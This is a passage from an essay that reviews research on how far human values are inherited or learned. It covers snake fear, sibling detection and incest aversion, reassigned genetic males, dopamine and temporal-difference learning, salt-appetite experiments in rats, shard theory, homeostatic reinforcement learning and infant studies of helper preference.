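Children could then learn the fear from their parents, but they don't simply copy it. In *From words to worries*, Reider, Landry Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked 31 parents in the United States and 31 in Hong Kong to read a picture book about animals with their children, most of them about six. Parents and children in both places spoke more negatively about snakes and spiders than about lizards and turtles. The Hong Kong parents were more afraid of snakes than the American parents and spoke of them more negatively, yet their children reported less fear of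 snakes than the American children. The two groups differ in many other ways, so negative talk may still frighten individual children.

Monkeys inherit a readiness to learn fear of snakes from another monkey's panic. People may well inherit both a tendency to pay attention to snakes and a readiness to learn to fear them, though the evidence is better for attention. The fear itself is therefore probably not inherited in monkeys or people. A crude detector could produce either the attention or the readiness to learn, as in Byrnes's account of learning to fear spiders, as long as it first triggers something closer to alertness than to dread.

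### How a child could tell who her siblings are

A snake at least looks like a snake, but a child can't see whether another child has the same parents. This matters because natural selection favours helping a relative when

r × b > c,

where r is how closely related the two are (½ for full siblings and 0 for strangers), b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper, both measured in descendants. Selection also disfavours having children with a sibling, because those children are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful genetic variant. Genes that made people generous towards their siblings and sexually uninterested in them could spread, but only if the brain had some way to estimate r. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* describes the cues that animals use, which include smell, appearance, living in the same place and having been together early in life.

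In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck suggested that children who grow up together become sexually indifferent or averse to each other, whether or not they are related. This is hard to test in ordinary families, because brothers and sisters also know that they are related and have usually learned that incest is wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for unrelated children who grew up together.

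One such place was the kibbutz, a collective settlement in Israel. Many kibbutzim raised children in communal houses, grouped by age. Nobody forbade members of a group to marry each other, but when Joseph Shepher examined nearly 3,000 marriages of people from kibbutzim in 1971, he found only 14 between members of the same group. In eight of these couples, the partners had joined the same group after the age of six. Shepher concluded that early childhood, up to about six, is a sensitive period for developing the aversion. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* points out that 12 of the couples were in the same group only after the age of three, so his reasoning could equally support a period that ends at three. A sample of 14 marriages is too small to show whether the period ends at three or six.

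It is also hard to estimate how many marriages to expect without any aversion, because the groups were small, many young people met partners during military service, and women often marry men a few years older than themselves. In 2009, Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai tried to measure aversion more directly by interviewing 60 adults who had grown up in communal houses. Most said they had felt no sexual aversion to their peers, and many remembered being attracted to some of them. Shor and Simchai think people avoided relationships within the group mainly because it was close-knit and a romance could have disrupted it.

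These interviews are strong evidence against the idea that growing up together produces strong disgust in everyone. They are weaker evidence against a milder version of Westermarck's idea, in which attraction falls as the years together increase. Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel tested that version in 2012, also with people from kibbutzim. The longer two people had lived in the same group, the more averse they were to sex with each other and the more willing to help each other. Both studies asked adults about feelings from long ago, so either could reflect what people had come to believe about their childhoods.

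In Taiwan, some families arranged "minor marriages", in which they adopted a young girl and raised her with the son she would later marry. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared thousands of these marriages with marriages between people who had met as adults. The couples who had grown up together had fewer children and divorced more often. But minor marriages also had low status, and families often treated the adopted girls badly, which could also explain these differences. Wolf's best reply was that couples had more children if the girl had been older when she arrived. A girl adopted at eight entered the same low-status kind of marriage as one adopted at one, but had spent less of early childhood with her future husband. Still, a girl adopted earlier may also have been treated badly for longer.

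The Taiwanese evidence is especially useful for distinguishing Westermarck's idea from learning by instruction, because adults had told these children that they would marry. If people learned whom to desire from what their families said, the couples should have had no special difficulty.

### Two cues and how they misfire

In *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007), Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed that the brain uses two cues to estimate how closely related another person is. The cues are the number of years the two lived together in childhood and having seen one's own mother care for the other person as a newborn. The estimate affects both generosity and sexual aversion towards that person.

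Researchers asked several hundred people how many favours they did for a sibling, whether they would donate a kidney to the sibling, how disgusting they would find sex with the sibling, and how wrong they considered incest between other people. Younger siblings can't have seen an elder sibling as a newborn, and those who had lived with the elder one for longer tended to be more generous and more averse to incest. People who had seen their mother with the newborn sibling showed high generosity and aversion regardless of how long they had lived together. *Investigating the detection of parent-child relationships in early childhood* describes this sight as people's strongest cue to who their siblings were.

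These cues would have been right most of the time in our ancestors' families, but should go wrong in predictable ways when the usual circumstances change.

| Relationship | True r | Saw own mother with the other as a newborn | Childhood years together | Predicted generosity and aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elder child towards a full sibling | ½ | Yes | Usually many | Strong, even after few years |
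| Elder child towards a half-sibling with the same mother | ¼ | Yes | Usually many | As strong as towards a full sibling |
| Younger child towards a full sibling | ½ | No | Usually many | Stronger with more years |
| Members of one kibbutz group | 0 | No | Often many | Stronger with more years |
| Stepsiblings who meet at 15 | 0 | No | Few | Weak |
| Full siblings adopted into different homes at birth | ½ | No | None | None from these cues |

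Kibbutz peers knew that they weren't siblings, so any effect the cues had on them occurred despite that knowledge. Siblings who first meet as adults know that they are related but have had neither cue. They may still avoid a sexual relationship because they think it wrong, and may be generous to each other because they value family, but the proposed mechanism would not contribute to either behaviour.

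Later research supports the model fairly well on generosity but less consistently on aversion. Daniel Sznycer and colleagues reported in 2016 that both cues predicted generosity between siblings in samples from several countries. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* found that living together influenced relations between siblings more than genetic relatedness did, as the model predicts when the two don't match. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* studied women's reactions to stories about incest. Women who had lived longer with a sister reacted with more disgust and stronger moral judgment, but years with a brother had no such effect. This fits the model poorly, since brothers are the siblings with whom a woman most needs to avoid sex. However, the sample was small, and some of the stories involved the women's real brothers or sisters, which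 may have affected their answers.

Ordinary learning could also explain the generosity. Two people who have lived together for 15 years have had many more chances to become fond of each other than stepsiblings who meet at 15. Learning less easily explains why years together should matter less to an elder child who saw the younger one with their mother soon after birth. Perhaps elder children grow attached to babies they help to look after. If so, caring for the baby would matter more than seeing it with their mother. Researchers could test this by comparing elder siblings who helped with those who only watched.

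The aversion is better evidence for something inherited, because familiarity and affection don't generally make people averse to sex with each other. If Lieberman and her colleagues are right, the genome specifies crude detectors and a rule for changing the reward function towards particular people, but not what anyone's brother looks like. This is close to how Cannell thinks proxies work, and it would give people a specific feeling about siblings without genes having to locate the learned concept of a sibling.

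### Genetic males raised as girls

If upbringing determined which sex people find attractive, genetic males raised as girls would usually grow up to be attracted to men, as most women are. Researchers could not ethically test this, but in the second half of the twentieth century doctors did something close to it. Some boys are born with cloacal exstrophy, a rare malformation of the lower abdomen in which the penis is often divided, very small or missing. A few others lost the penis in surgical accidents. Doctors thought such children would be happier as girls, so they removed the testicles, surgically altered the genitals and told the parents to raise them as daughters.

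In *Sexual Orientation, Controversy, and Science* (2016), Michael Bailey and colleagues reviewed the published cases of males raised as girls. They found only seven in which anyone had reported whom the person was later attracted to, and all seven were attracted mainly or entirely to women. In the best-known case, David Reimer lost his penis in a botched circumcision as a baby. His parents raised him as a girl named Brenda, but he later chose to live as a man and married a woman. A Canadian patient with a similar injury continued to live as a woman and described herself as bisexual, though more attracted to women.

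Seven is a very small sample. Even if only 65 per cent of such people were attracted to women, all seven would be about one time in 20 (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). But if upbringing were decisive, the figure should be no higher than among women generally, a few per cent. At 5 per cent, the chance that all seven would be attracted to women is less than one in a billion. That calculation assumes that the published cases are typical, and surprising cases may be more likely to be published. For the true figure to be 5 per cent, however, more than 130 similar people attracted to men would have to be missing from the record.

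The upbringing also differed somewhat from other girls'. The parents knew what had happened, the children went through repeated operations and examinations, and Reimer was nearly two when his parents began to raise him as a girl. A critic could say that he had already been raised partly as a boy, or that his parents never fully treated him as a daughter. This might explain why some of the seven were unhappy as girls, but it explains less convincingly why none of them developed the usual attraction to men. Raising a genetic male as a girl apparently does little to change which sex he will be attracted to, though it may still affect whom he falls for, how he courts them and what he thinks about his attraction.

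### What the reassigned cases leave open

The seven people had a Y chromosome and had been exposed to male levels of androgens (hormones such as testosterone) in the womb, and some had functioning testicles for months after birth. Their cases can't separate these influences. They also don't explain why some men raised as boys are attracted to men, one of the questions genomic studies address.

Women with complete androgen insensitivity help to separate the effects of the Y chromosome from those of hormones. They have a Y chromosome and testicles that produce testosterone, but their cells can't respond to it, so they look female at birth and their parents raise them as girls. Most are attracted to men, unlike the seven reassigned people, who were also genetic males raised as girls. The Y chromosome alone therefore can't explain the reassigned people's attraction to women. Androgens acting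 on the brain are an obvious candidate, but the girls with androgen insensitivity also had more ordinary childhoods, because parents often don't learn about the condition until puberty.

*Sexuality and fertility desire in a large cohort of individuals* describes a similar pattern across a wider range of conditions in people with a Y chromosome. Most of those living as men are attracted to women, and most living as women are attracted to men. But exceptions are more common than among comparable people without these conditions, especially when androgens were active before birth.

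Congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a disorder of the adrenal glands, can also expose genetic females to unusually high androgen levels in the womb. *Sexual Orientation in Individuals With Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia* reviewed 15 studies of how women with the condition describe their sexual orientation. A majority called themselves heterosexual, though the share ranged from 40 to 100 per cent between studies. Between 3 and 20 per cent called themselves homosexual, and between 3.4 and 37 per cent bisexual. Several studies had fewer than 20 participants, which partly explains why the figures vary so much. Androgens before birth seem to make attraction to women more likely without determining it, perhaps because the dose or its timing differs from what a male fetus experiences.

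Even if androgens were the whole cause, they could work in different ways. In the fruit fly, FruM changes how particular neurons connect, and androgens might similarly alter the circuits that make some people's voices, bodies or smells sexually rewarding. That would change the reward function and involve an innate detector that distinguishes men from women. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed a less direct route in 1996. In his theory, biology influences children's temperament and the games they like, which determine whether they feel more at home with boys or girls. They later become attracted to the sex that seemed different from them. The seven reassigned cases are compatible with Bem's theory if the children preferred boys' games and felt out of place among girls, but their attraction to women would then depend on experiences their parents did not intend to provide.

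## Experiments on how the brain learns what to value

Even if hormones before birth determine whom someone finds attractive, she still has to learn where to meet such people. Likewise, an inherited liking for sweetness is little use to an animal that can't find sweet things. Neuroscientists have a fairly exact theory of how brains learn what leads to reward, but its simplest version can't explain the results of some experiments.

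### Learning from errors in prediction

The theory uses a rule called temporal-difference learning, in which the learner corrects each prediction of reward by comparing it with what happens a moment later. Whenever one situation gives way to the next, the learner calculates an error:

error = reward + γ × next value − current value.

The current value is the learned value estimate for the situation that has just ended, and the next value is the estimate for the one that follows. The number γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learner then corrects its estimate by a fraction α of the error, where α is the learning rate:

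new value = current value + α × error.

Suppose a monkey sees a light, hears a valve click a second later, and then gets juice that produces 10 units of reward. The light and the click both start with a value of 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. On the first trial, the click produces no error, because neither the light nor the click has any value yet. The juice then produces an error of 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the click's value rises to 5.

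By the second trial, the click has a value of 5, so it produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 before any juice arrives. Half of this error is added to the light's value, which rises to 2.25. The third trial works in the same way.

| Trial | Error when the click follows the light | Light's new value | Error when the juice follows the click | Click's new value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
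| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

After many more trials, the click's value approaches 10 and the light's approaches 9, although juice never comes directly after the light. The genome has to supply only the reward for juice and the machinery that applies the rule.

Once the monkey has learned, the juice no longer produces an error, because 10 − 10 = 0. If the light comes on at unpredictable times, it now produces an error of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the click sounds and no juice follows, the error is −10.

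### What dopamine neurons signal

Wolfram Schultz had seen a similar pattern in monkeys' brains. In *A neural substrate of prediction and reward* (1997), he and the theorists Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared his recordings of single dopamine neurons with the temporal-difference rule. Unexpected juice made the neurons fire in a burst. After a monkey had learned that a cue predicted juice, they fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, the neurons fired below their usual rate at about the time it was due.

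Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested whether the brain learns from these bursts, which the recordings don't show, in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*. Rats that already know that a sound predicts sugar water usually learn little about a light that later accompanies the sound, because the sugar water no longer surprises them. When the researchers stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar water arrived, the rats did learn about the light, apparently because the artificial burst acted as a prediction error.

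Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson think dopamine makes a reward or its cue attractive and hard to ignore, an effect they call "incentive salience", or "wanting". In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they argued that dopamine is responsible neither for the pleasure of a reward nor for learning about it. After they destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains, the rats still made their usual facial movements in response to sugar. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, they argue that pleasure, or "liking", depends on smaller and more fragile brain systems. An addict can therefore want a drug intensely while getting little pleasure from it.

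In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022), Jeong, Taylor and colleagues proposed a rival to temporal-difference models, in which animals learn backwards by searching their memories for what came before an important event. Dopamine, in this theory, marks which events are important enough to start this search. When mice got sugar water at random times, their dopamine response to it grew with experience, which the simplest temporal-difference models don't predict. But when Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) weakened the link between a cue and a reward in another mouse experiment, they found that a temporal-difference model explained the dopamine signals better than the backward-looking theory, as long as the model included a richer description of the mouse's situation.

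The prediction-error account is still the best-supported theory of how dopamine contributes to learning. Dopamine could also make cues attractive even if that account is right. Each of these accounts requires some events to matter to the animal before it has learned about them, so none explains by itself why juice is rewarding.

### Taste cells with a built-in value

In *The receptors and coding logic for bitter taste*, Mueller, Hoon and colleagues (2005), working with Charles Zuker's laboratory, engineered mice whose sweet-sensing tongue cells contained a receptor for a bitter substance. These mice were strongly attracted to the substance, while mice with the same receptor in their bitter-sensing cells avoided it. The attraction therefore depends on which cells the substance activates, and genes can make a chemical rewarding by determining which cells detect it.

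Wang, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2018) followed the signals further in *The coding of valence and identity in the mammalian taste system*. In the mouse's taste cortex, separate areas respond to sweet and bitter, and they send signals to different parts of the amygdala. While mice drank plain water, stimulating the sweet pathway made the water attractive, and stimulating the bitter one made it aversive. With neurons in the amygdala silenced, mice could still tell sweet from bitter but no longer acted as though they liked one and disliked the other. Recognising a taste and liking or disliking it evidently depend on partly separate circuits.

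These results seem to conflict with Byrnes's theory, because a cortex and amygdala that learn from scratch shouldn't start with areas that already make things attractive or aversive. He could reply that even a young mouse has tasted milk, and that inherited taste circuits in the brainstem could have trained the areas above them. This is plausible because when Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren disconnected rats' brainstems from the rest of their brains in 1978, the rats still swallowed sugar solution and rejected bitter quinine. The tongue experiments are the clearest evidence that mice inherit a reward for sweetness, whether or not the areas above the brainstem have to be trained.

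### Thirsty rats and sugar water

An animal can inherit a reward without knowing when it is available. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) describes an experiment by Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson that showed this. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers later tested the rats when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected so that the rats couldn't learn anything new. Sugar water would have helped with their thirst, unlike the dry pellets, but the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

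Other rats had drunk the sugar water while thirsty before they saw the lever. In the test, they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Rats apparently have to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it is especially good then. Psychologists call this incentive learning.

When other researchers tried to repeat the result with weaker sugar water, thirsty rats went for the lever at once. Dickinson and Balleine also found this, and suggested that weak sugar water tasted enough like plain water for the rats to apply what they already knew about thirst. If they are right, this is an example of a learned value estimate spreading to similar things.

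The rats' behaviour also depended on how close they were to the food. Balleine trained some hungry rats to press a lever for food, then tested them when they were full. They still pressed the lever often but seldom opened the flap of the food dispenser. The food no longer appealed to them when they got near it, even though the lever still seemed worth pressing.

Dickinson had a similar experience in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and happily set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. He had already acquired an aversion to watermelon, but just thinking about the fruit didn't trigger it.

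### A sudden taste for a hated lever

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson and Berridge found that animals sometimes don't need incentive learning. They worked with 12 rats that had always had enough salt. Sometimes a metal lever slid out of the wall while a sound played, and then a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever on the opposite wall predicted sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and retreat from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

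After at least 50 pairings of each kind, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce the hormonal signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The rats had always found the salt solution disgusting, but the first time the salt lever appeared, they went to it within seconds, sniffed it and gnawed it.

The change was specific to salt. The rats treated the sugar lever as before and went on ignoring the third lever. Near the end of the salt lever's appearances, over 80 per cent of the rats licked their paws or stuck out their tongues, as rats do when something tastes good. When the researchers later gave them the salty solution again, they did seem to like it. A few days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the rats were no longer attracted to the lever, although they hadn't tasted such a strong solution since.

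A simple account in which the brain stores one value for each cue can't explain this. Suppose the disgusting taste is worth −10. After 50 pairings, the lever's value should also be close to −10. The injections change the rat's body but give it no new experience of the lever, so the stored value doesn't change. Even if salt were now worth +10 and the learning rate were as high as 0.5, one taste of the solution would only raise the lever's value to 0, and the rat would need a second taste to make it positive, but the rats approached the lever before tasting anything.

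The rats' brains must have predicted the salty taste and judged it by the body's present need. Storing a separate value for each bodily state does little to explain the result, because the rats had never been short of salt and so had no stored value for the lever in that state. Planning from remembered rewards also fails, since a rat that correctly expected salt would remember only that it was horrible. The rats can't have learned that salt is good when the body lacks it, so they must have inherited that rule in some form.

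Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a way to add the body's state to the temporal-difference rule. For a cue like the salt lever, the model can be written as

attraction of the cue = learned reward + log κ + γ × next value,

where κ represents the state of the brain's motivational system. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so only the learned value counts. When the rat needs salt, κ becomes large, and a negative total can become positive. If κ simply multiplied the learned value, a larger κ would make the salt lever even more repulsive. The equation describes the reversal but doesn't explain why κ rises for the salt lever and not for the other two.

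Byrnes's explanation is that the rat's brain has a short-term predictor for salt, which learned to respond to the lever. The predictor's output is the same whether or not the rat needs salt, but the steering subsystem evaluates it as bad in a healthy rat and very good in one that lacks salt.

Byrnes thinks the rats in Balleine and Dickinson's experiment lacked a similar prediction because the drink was too far removed from the lever. The salty solution arrived the instant the lever retracted, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to walk to a dispenser and open its flap. Predictions of particular tastes and bodily reactions may reach only a few seconds ahead, while general value estimates reach much further. This fits well with the finding that full rats pressed the lever but left the flap alone. Salt itself probably isn't the reason for the difference, because Byrnes reports that rats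 still need incentive learning when researchers use salt in experiments like Balleine and Dickinson's.

He also points out a weakness in the salt experiment. The rats may have been very slightly short of salt at times while growing up, and their ordinary food presumably tasted a little salty, so they could have already learned that salt is good when they need it. That isn't his main guess, and it would require the rats to generalise from faintly salty food to a solution that had disgusted them 50 times. But nobody can rule it out from this experiment alone.

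Dopamine's role is also uncertain. Robinson and Berridge found that the lever and the salt deficiency together greatly increased activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives a lot of dopamine. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reported that dopamine neurons respond differently to salt when an animal lacks it. But blocking the dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change the animals' appetite for salt. The lever might still need dopamine to become attractive, since wanting salt is different from being drawn to a cue for it.

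### Shards: influences that reward leaves behind

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, is an attempt to explain how reward produces values that last for most of a person's life, unlike a rat's interest in a lever paired with salt, which comes and goes within days. A shard is an influence, strengthened by past reward, that affects decisions in certain contexts.

In one of Pope and Turner's examples, a baby drinks from a juice pouch. The sweetness sets off an inherited reward circuit, which strengthens whatever the brain was doing just before, such as reaching for the pouch. At first this produces little more than a reflex to grab juice when it is in view. As the child understands the world better, this learned influence, called a shard, begins to favour plans that lead to juice, such as walking to the fridge. Other shards favour other plans, and the child's decision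 depends on how strongly each one is active. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives a social example. A friend's smile is rewarding, so it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, perhaps the idea of telling a joke. Later, being near the friend inclines the person to spend time with her.

On this account, people end up valuing the friend or the juice, and not necessarily the reward signal that created the shard. Someone who loves her daughter would refuse a drug that gave her the same feelings but made her forget the girl, because thinking about taking it would activate her concern for her daughter. This makes the theory attractive, since people do seem to care about things outside their own heads. A shard is closer to "value" in the sense of what a person cares about than in the sense of a prediction of reward.

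Pope made the account more specific in 2023 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He said people's values influence both which plans come to mind and which of those plans they prefer. For example, someone working out how to get his mother out of a burning building thinks of the fire brigade, and it doesn't occur to him that an explosion would also get her out. Pope accepts that the genome specifies some behavioural circuits exactly but, like other shard theorists, thinks the cortex starts out with little information about behaviour.

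In shard theory, therefore, the genome specifies little beyond simple reward circuits and a general learning system. The salt experiment suggests that this is too little, at least for rats, because past reward and punishment had given them reasons only to avoid the lever. Shard theorists could add an inherited circuit that responds to predicted salt according to the body's needs, which their theory allows. But then inherited circuitry would explain more of the behaviour and learned shards less, and that circuitry would look more like Byrnes's steering subsystem.

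ErisApprentice (2024) makes a different criticism in *Shard Theory*. The theory's emphasis on context fits well with what psychologists know about conditioning, but it neglects top-down influences, which could make value learning less tied to particular situations. For example, a person who decides that eating meat is wrong may change what she eats in restaurants, at barbecues and at her grandmother's house all at once, without a separate reward in each place.

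### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from the body's needs. The body keeps quantities such as temperature, water and blood sugar close to preferred levels, called setpoints. Keramati and Gutkin define drive, D, as the body's overall distance from its setpoints:

D = (Σ |setpoint − current level|ⁿ)^(1/m),

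where the sum covers all the regulated quantities, and n and m determine how sharply large shortages count. The reward from a drink or a meal is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D before − D after.

If n is 4 and m is 2, an animal that is short of 6 units of water and nothing else has a drive of 36. A drink of 2 units lowers the drive to 16, so the reward is 20. If the animal is short of only 3 units, the same drink gives a reward of 8. If it isn't thirsty at all, the drink takes it past the setpoint and gives a reward of −4. The reward also depends on other needs. If the animal is short of 6 units of water and 10 of food, the drink gives a reward of only about 5, because most of the animal's drive comes from hunger.

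Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises reward of this kind also keeps its body as close as possible to its setpoints over time, as long as it values later rewards less than sooner ones. If it valued them equally, it could starve for a week and then eat, and the reward for eating would cancel out the punishment for starving. They suggest this as one reason animals are impatient.

The theory also explains why animals act before they need to. Alcohol lowers body temperature. When animals received a distinctive cue before each daily injection of alcohol, their temperature fell less and less over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal learned to do the same, because warming up early kept it closer to its setpoint.

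This theory requires the genome to specify more than shard theory does. Genes would have to supply the setpoints, sensors for each quantity and a rule for combining them. They would also have to supply rough estimates of how food or drink with a given taste will affect the body, because an animal has to stop drinking before the water reaches its blood. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that errors in these estimates could help explain why people overeat very tasty food.

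The theory easily explains why strong salt becomes pleasant to a rat that needs it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) extends the explanation to the dopamine response. The rat's response to the lever is harder to explain because, in the simplest version of the theory, the rat updates the lever's value only after the salt has reduced its drive, so it should still avoid the lever the first time. The theory needs a second step, in which the brain predicts the taste and works out how much it would reduce the current drive.

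*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies the theory to eating over longer periods, but that is still far from explaining why people care about fairness or football. The theory could be extended with setpoints for things other than nutrients. Company might be one, given the mouse circuit that makes isolation unpleasant. An inherited setpoint seems less plausible for something like wanting to know the truth about the Roman Empire.

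### Goals that people set themselves

In *Where does value come from?* (2019), Juechems and Summerfield raise a problem for any theory that treats reward as given. A program trained to play a video game gets its score from the game, but the natural world has no score, so an animal's brain has to produce its own reward. They propose that animals track where they are and where they want to be on several dimensions, and try to reduce the distance. The value of a thing then depends on which distance matters at the moment. A thirsty person might prefer an orange to a car, while someone who has to be in another town by noon would take the car.

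For hunger and thirst, the idea that progress towards a target acts as reward is close to Keramati and Gutkin's theory. But a person can also adopt a target that no gene specifies, such as finishing a degree or running a marathon, and progress towards it can also act as reward. The genome would have to supply some basic needs and a general ability to set targets and register progress, but not targets like these.

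There is some direct evidence that people can learn to value an outcome because it is their goal. In *Executive function assigns value to novel, goal-congruent outcomes* (2022), McDougle, Ballard and colleagues asked people to learn which choices led to a picture that the experimenters had named as the goal. The pictures were new to the participants and worth nothing in themselves. People learned from them reliably, and brain scans showed reward-like signals in areas linked to dopamine. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, which helps people follow instructions and plans, seemed to influence these signals.

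### A man who still cooks

The three theories lead to different predictions about a value that persists after its original purpose is gone. Suppose a man learned to cook as a student, when he was always hungry and his flatmates praised his food. Forty years later he has plenty to eat and lives alone, but he still spends his Sundays cooking a complicated stew.

Shard theory attributes this to the early rewards, which left an influence on his decisions that his kitchen still activates. But temporal-difference learning implies that a value estimate should fall once the reward stops, so the theory needs to explain why the influence lasts. Experiments on habits provide a partial explanation. Rats that have pressed a lever for food many times keep pressing it even after the food has lost its value to them. The man might cook out of a similar habit, but that wouldn't explain why he buys new recipe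 books.

According to the homeostatic theory, an amateur cook's interest in cooking should rise and fall with some need. If he cooks just as eagerly after a large lunch, hunger isn't the need, and either another need explains his interest or the theory doesn't apply. According to the goal-based theory, he wants to get a stew right, and he should lose interest once he has mastered it unless he moves on to something harder. Researchers could test these predictions by following people who take up a hobby and recording how their interest changes when the praise stops, when they need the hobby less and when they reach their targets.

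The theories could each be right about different values. Experiments support state-dependent rewards for salt and water in rats, and rewards from arbitrary goals in people. Nobody seems to have tested shard theory directly, and its proponents haven't yet said how to identify a shard in a brain or count a person's shards. Participants in the picture experiment had presumably agreed to treat a picture as success because they already wanted to be paid, to do well or to please the researchers, so the experiment can't show where those wishes came from.

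## How moral and social values are acquired

People think it wrong to cheat a stranger, and some would give up a lot to avoid doing it. Suppose a woman finds a wallet in an empty street and returns it with the money inside. She might have inherited some of the content of this value, such as a readiness to see taking other people's things as wrong. Or she might have inherited only drives, such as sympathy and a wish for other people's good opinion, and learned from those around her what they approve of. Or she might have learned even to care about rules, using learning machinery and rewards that serve many other purposes. Each account has to explain why she returns the wallet when nobody is watching.

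### Babies who prefer helpers

Much of the case for inherited moral content comes from a puppet experiment with babies. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character, the helper, then pushed it up from below, and another, the hinderer, pushed it down from above. When a researcher offered the babies both characters, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Other babies preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer. Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that babies judge others by how they treat third parties, and that this ability is innate.

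The babies may have preferred the helper for a simpler reason. Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) that the climber bounced up and down when the helper got it to the top, which babies might enjoy. In their own version of the experiment, babies preferred whichever character they had seen with the bouncing, even if it was the hinderer. Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) that the eyes of Scarf's climber did not point steadily up the hill, so the babies may not have understood what it was trying to do. When she varied where the climber's eyes pointed, babies preferred the helper only if the climber looked towards the top.

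Other teams had mixed results. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (2015) reported two failed attempts to replicate a related experiment, and *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020) found no preference in older babies either. A 2018 meta-analysis by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian found that, across the studies they collected, about two in three babies chose the helpful character.

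Hamlin then helped lead a much larger test through ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that jointly repeat well-known infant experiments. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues published the results in late 2024 as *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and 567 provided usable data. Of the babies who watched the hill scene, 49 per cent chose the helper. In a control version, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 56 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from half. Lucca and colleagues concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, appears later, or does not exist.

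In *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), Michael Frank, a psychologist who took part in the project, says he thinks the original finding may have been a false positive. He thinks the new videos may also have been poor at eliciting a real preference, perhaps because they were too fast. The project tested many babies with a single set of videos, and in similar projects the procedure has affected the results more than the choice of participants. Frank doesn't find the explanation about the videos very comforting, because a group of experts had tried to design a version that would work. If babies show the preference only under narrow conditions, it is also less likely to influence whom they like in everyday life.

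Geraci, Surian and colleagues, including Hamlin, tested five-day-old babies in a hospital in Sicily for *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025). Each baby saw two looping animations side by side. In one, a grey ball tried twice to climb a slope, and a second ball pushed it to the top. In the other, the second ball pushed it to the bottom. The babies looked at the helping scene for 46 seconds on average and at the hindering scene for 30, and 14 of the 18 looked longer at helping. Other babies, who saw versions in which the first ball was a lifeless object, showed no reliable preference overall.

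The researchers repeated the helping experiment with 18 new babies, and again 14 looked longer at helping. If newborns had no preference, a split as uneven as the combined 28 to 8 would occur only about once in 800 times. But Geraci moved to another university before the team could repeat the control version, in which babies had looked much longer during the first minute at the lifeless ball being pushed down than at the one being pushed up. Something about the movements therefore attracted their attention even without a climber.

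In UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts—even to a five-day-old baby*, Hamlin says the finding "could be telling us something really important about human nature", but it may reflect something simpler than morality. The helper keeps the climber moving in the same direction, while the hinderer reverses it, and Geraci and colleagues accept that newborns might simply prefer characters whose movements align. In another of their experiments, newborns also looked longer at a ball that approached another ball than at one that backed away, though neither movement has moral content.

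The newborn and ManyBabies results can both be right, because the studies measured different things. A baby may inherit a mechanism that draws her attention to certain kinds of movement and still have no preference between two puppets at eight months. Hamlin discusses the conflict in *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), an episode of the podcast It's Innate. According to the episode notes, she has recently struggled to replicate classic findings in the laboratory but not online, which would fit Frank's suspicion that procedure matters a lot.

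### When children start to share as their neighbours do

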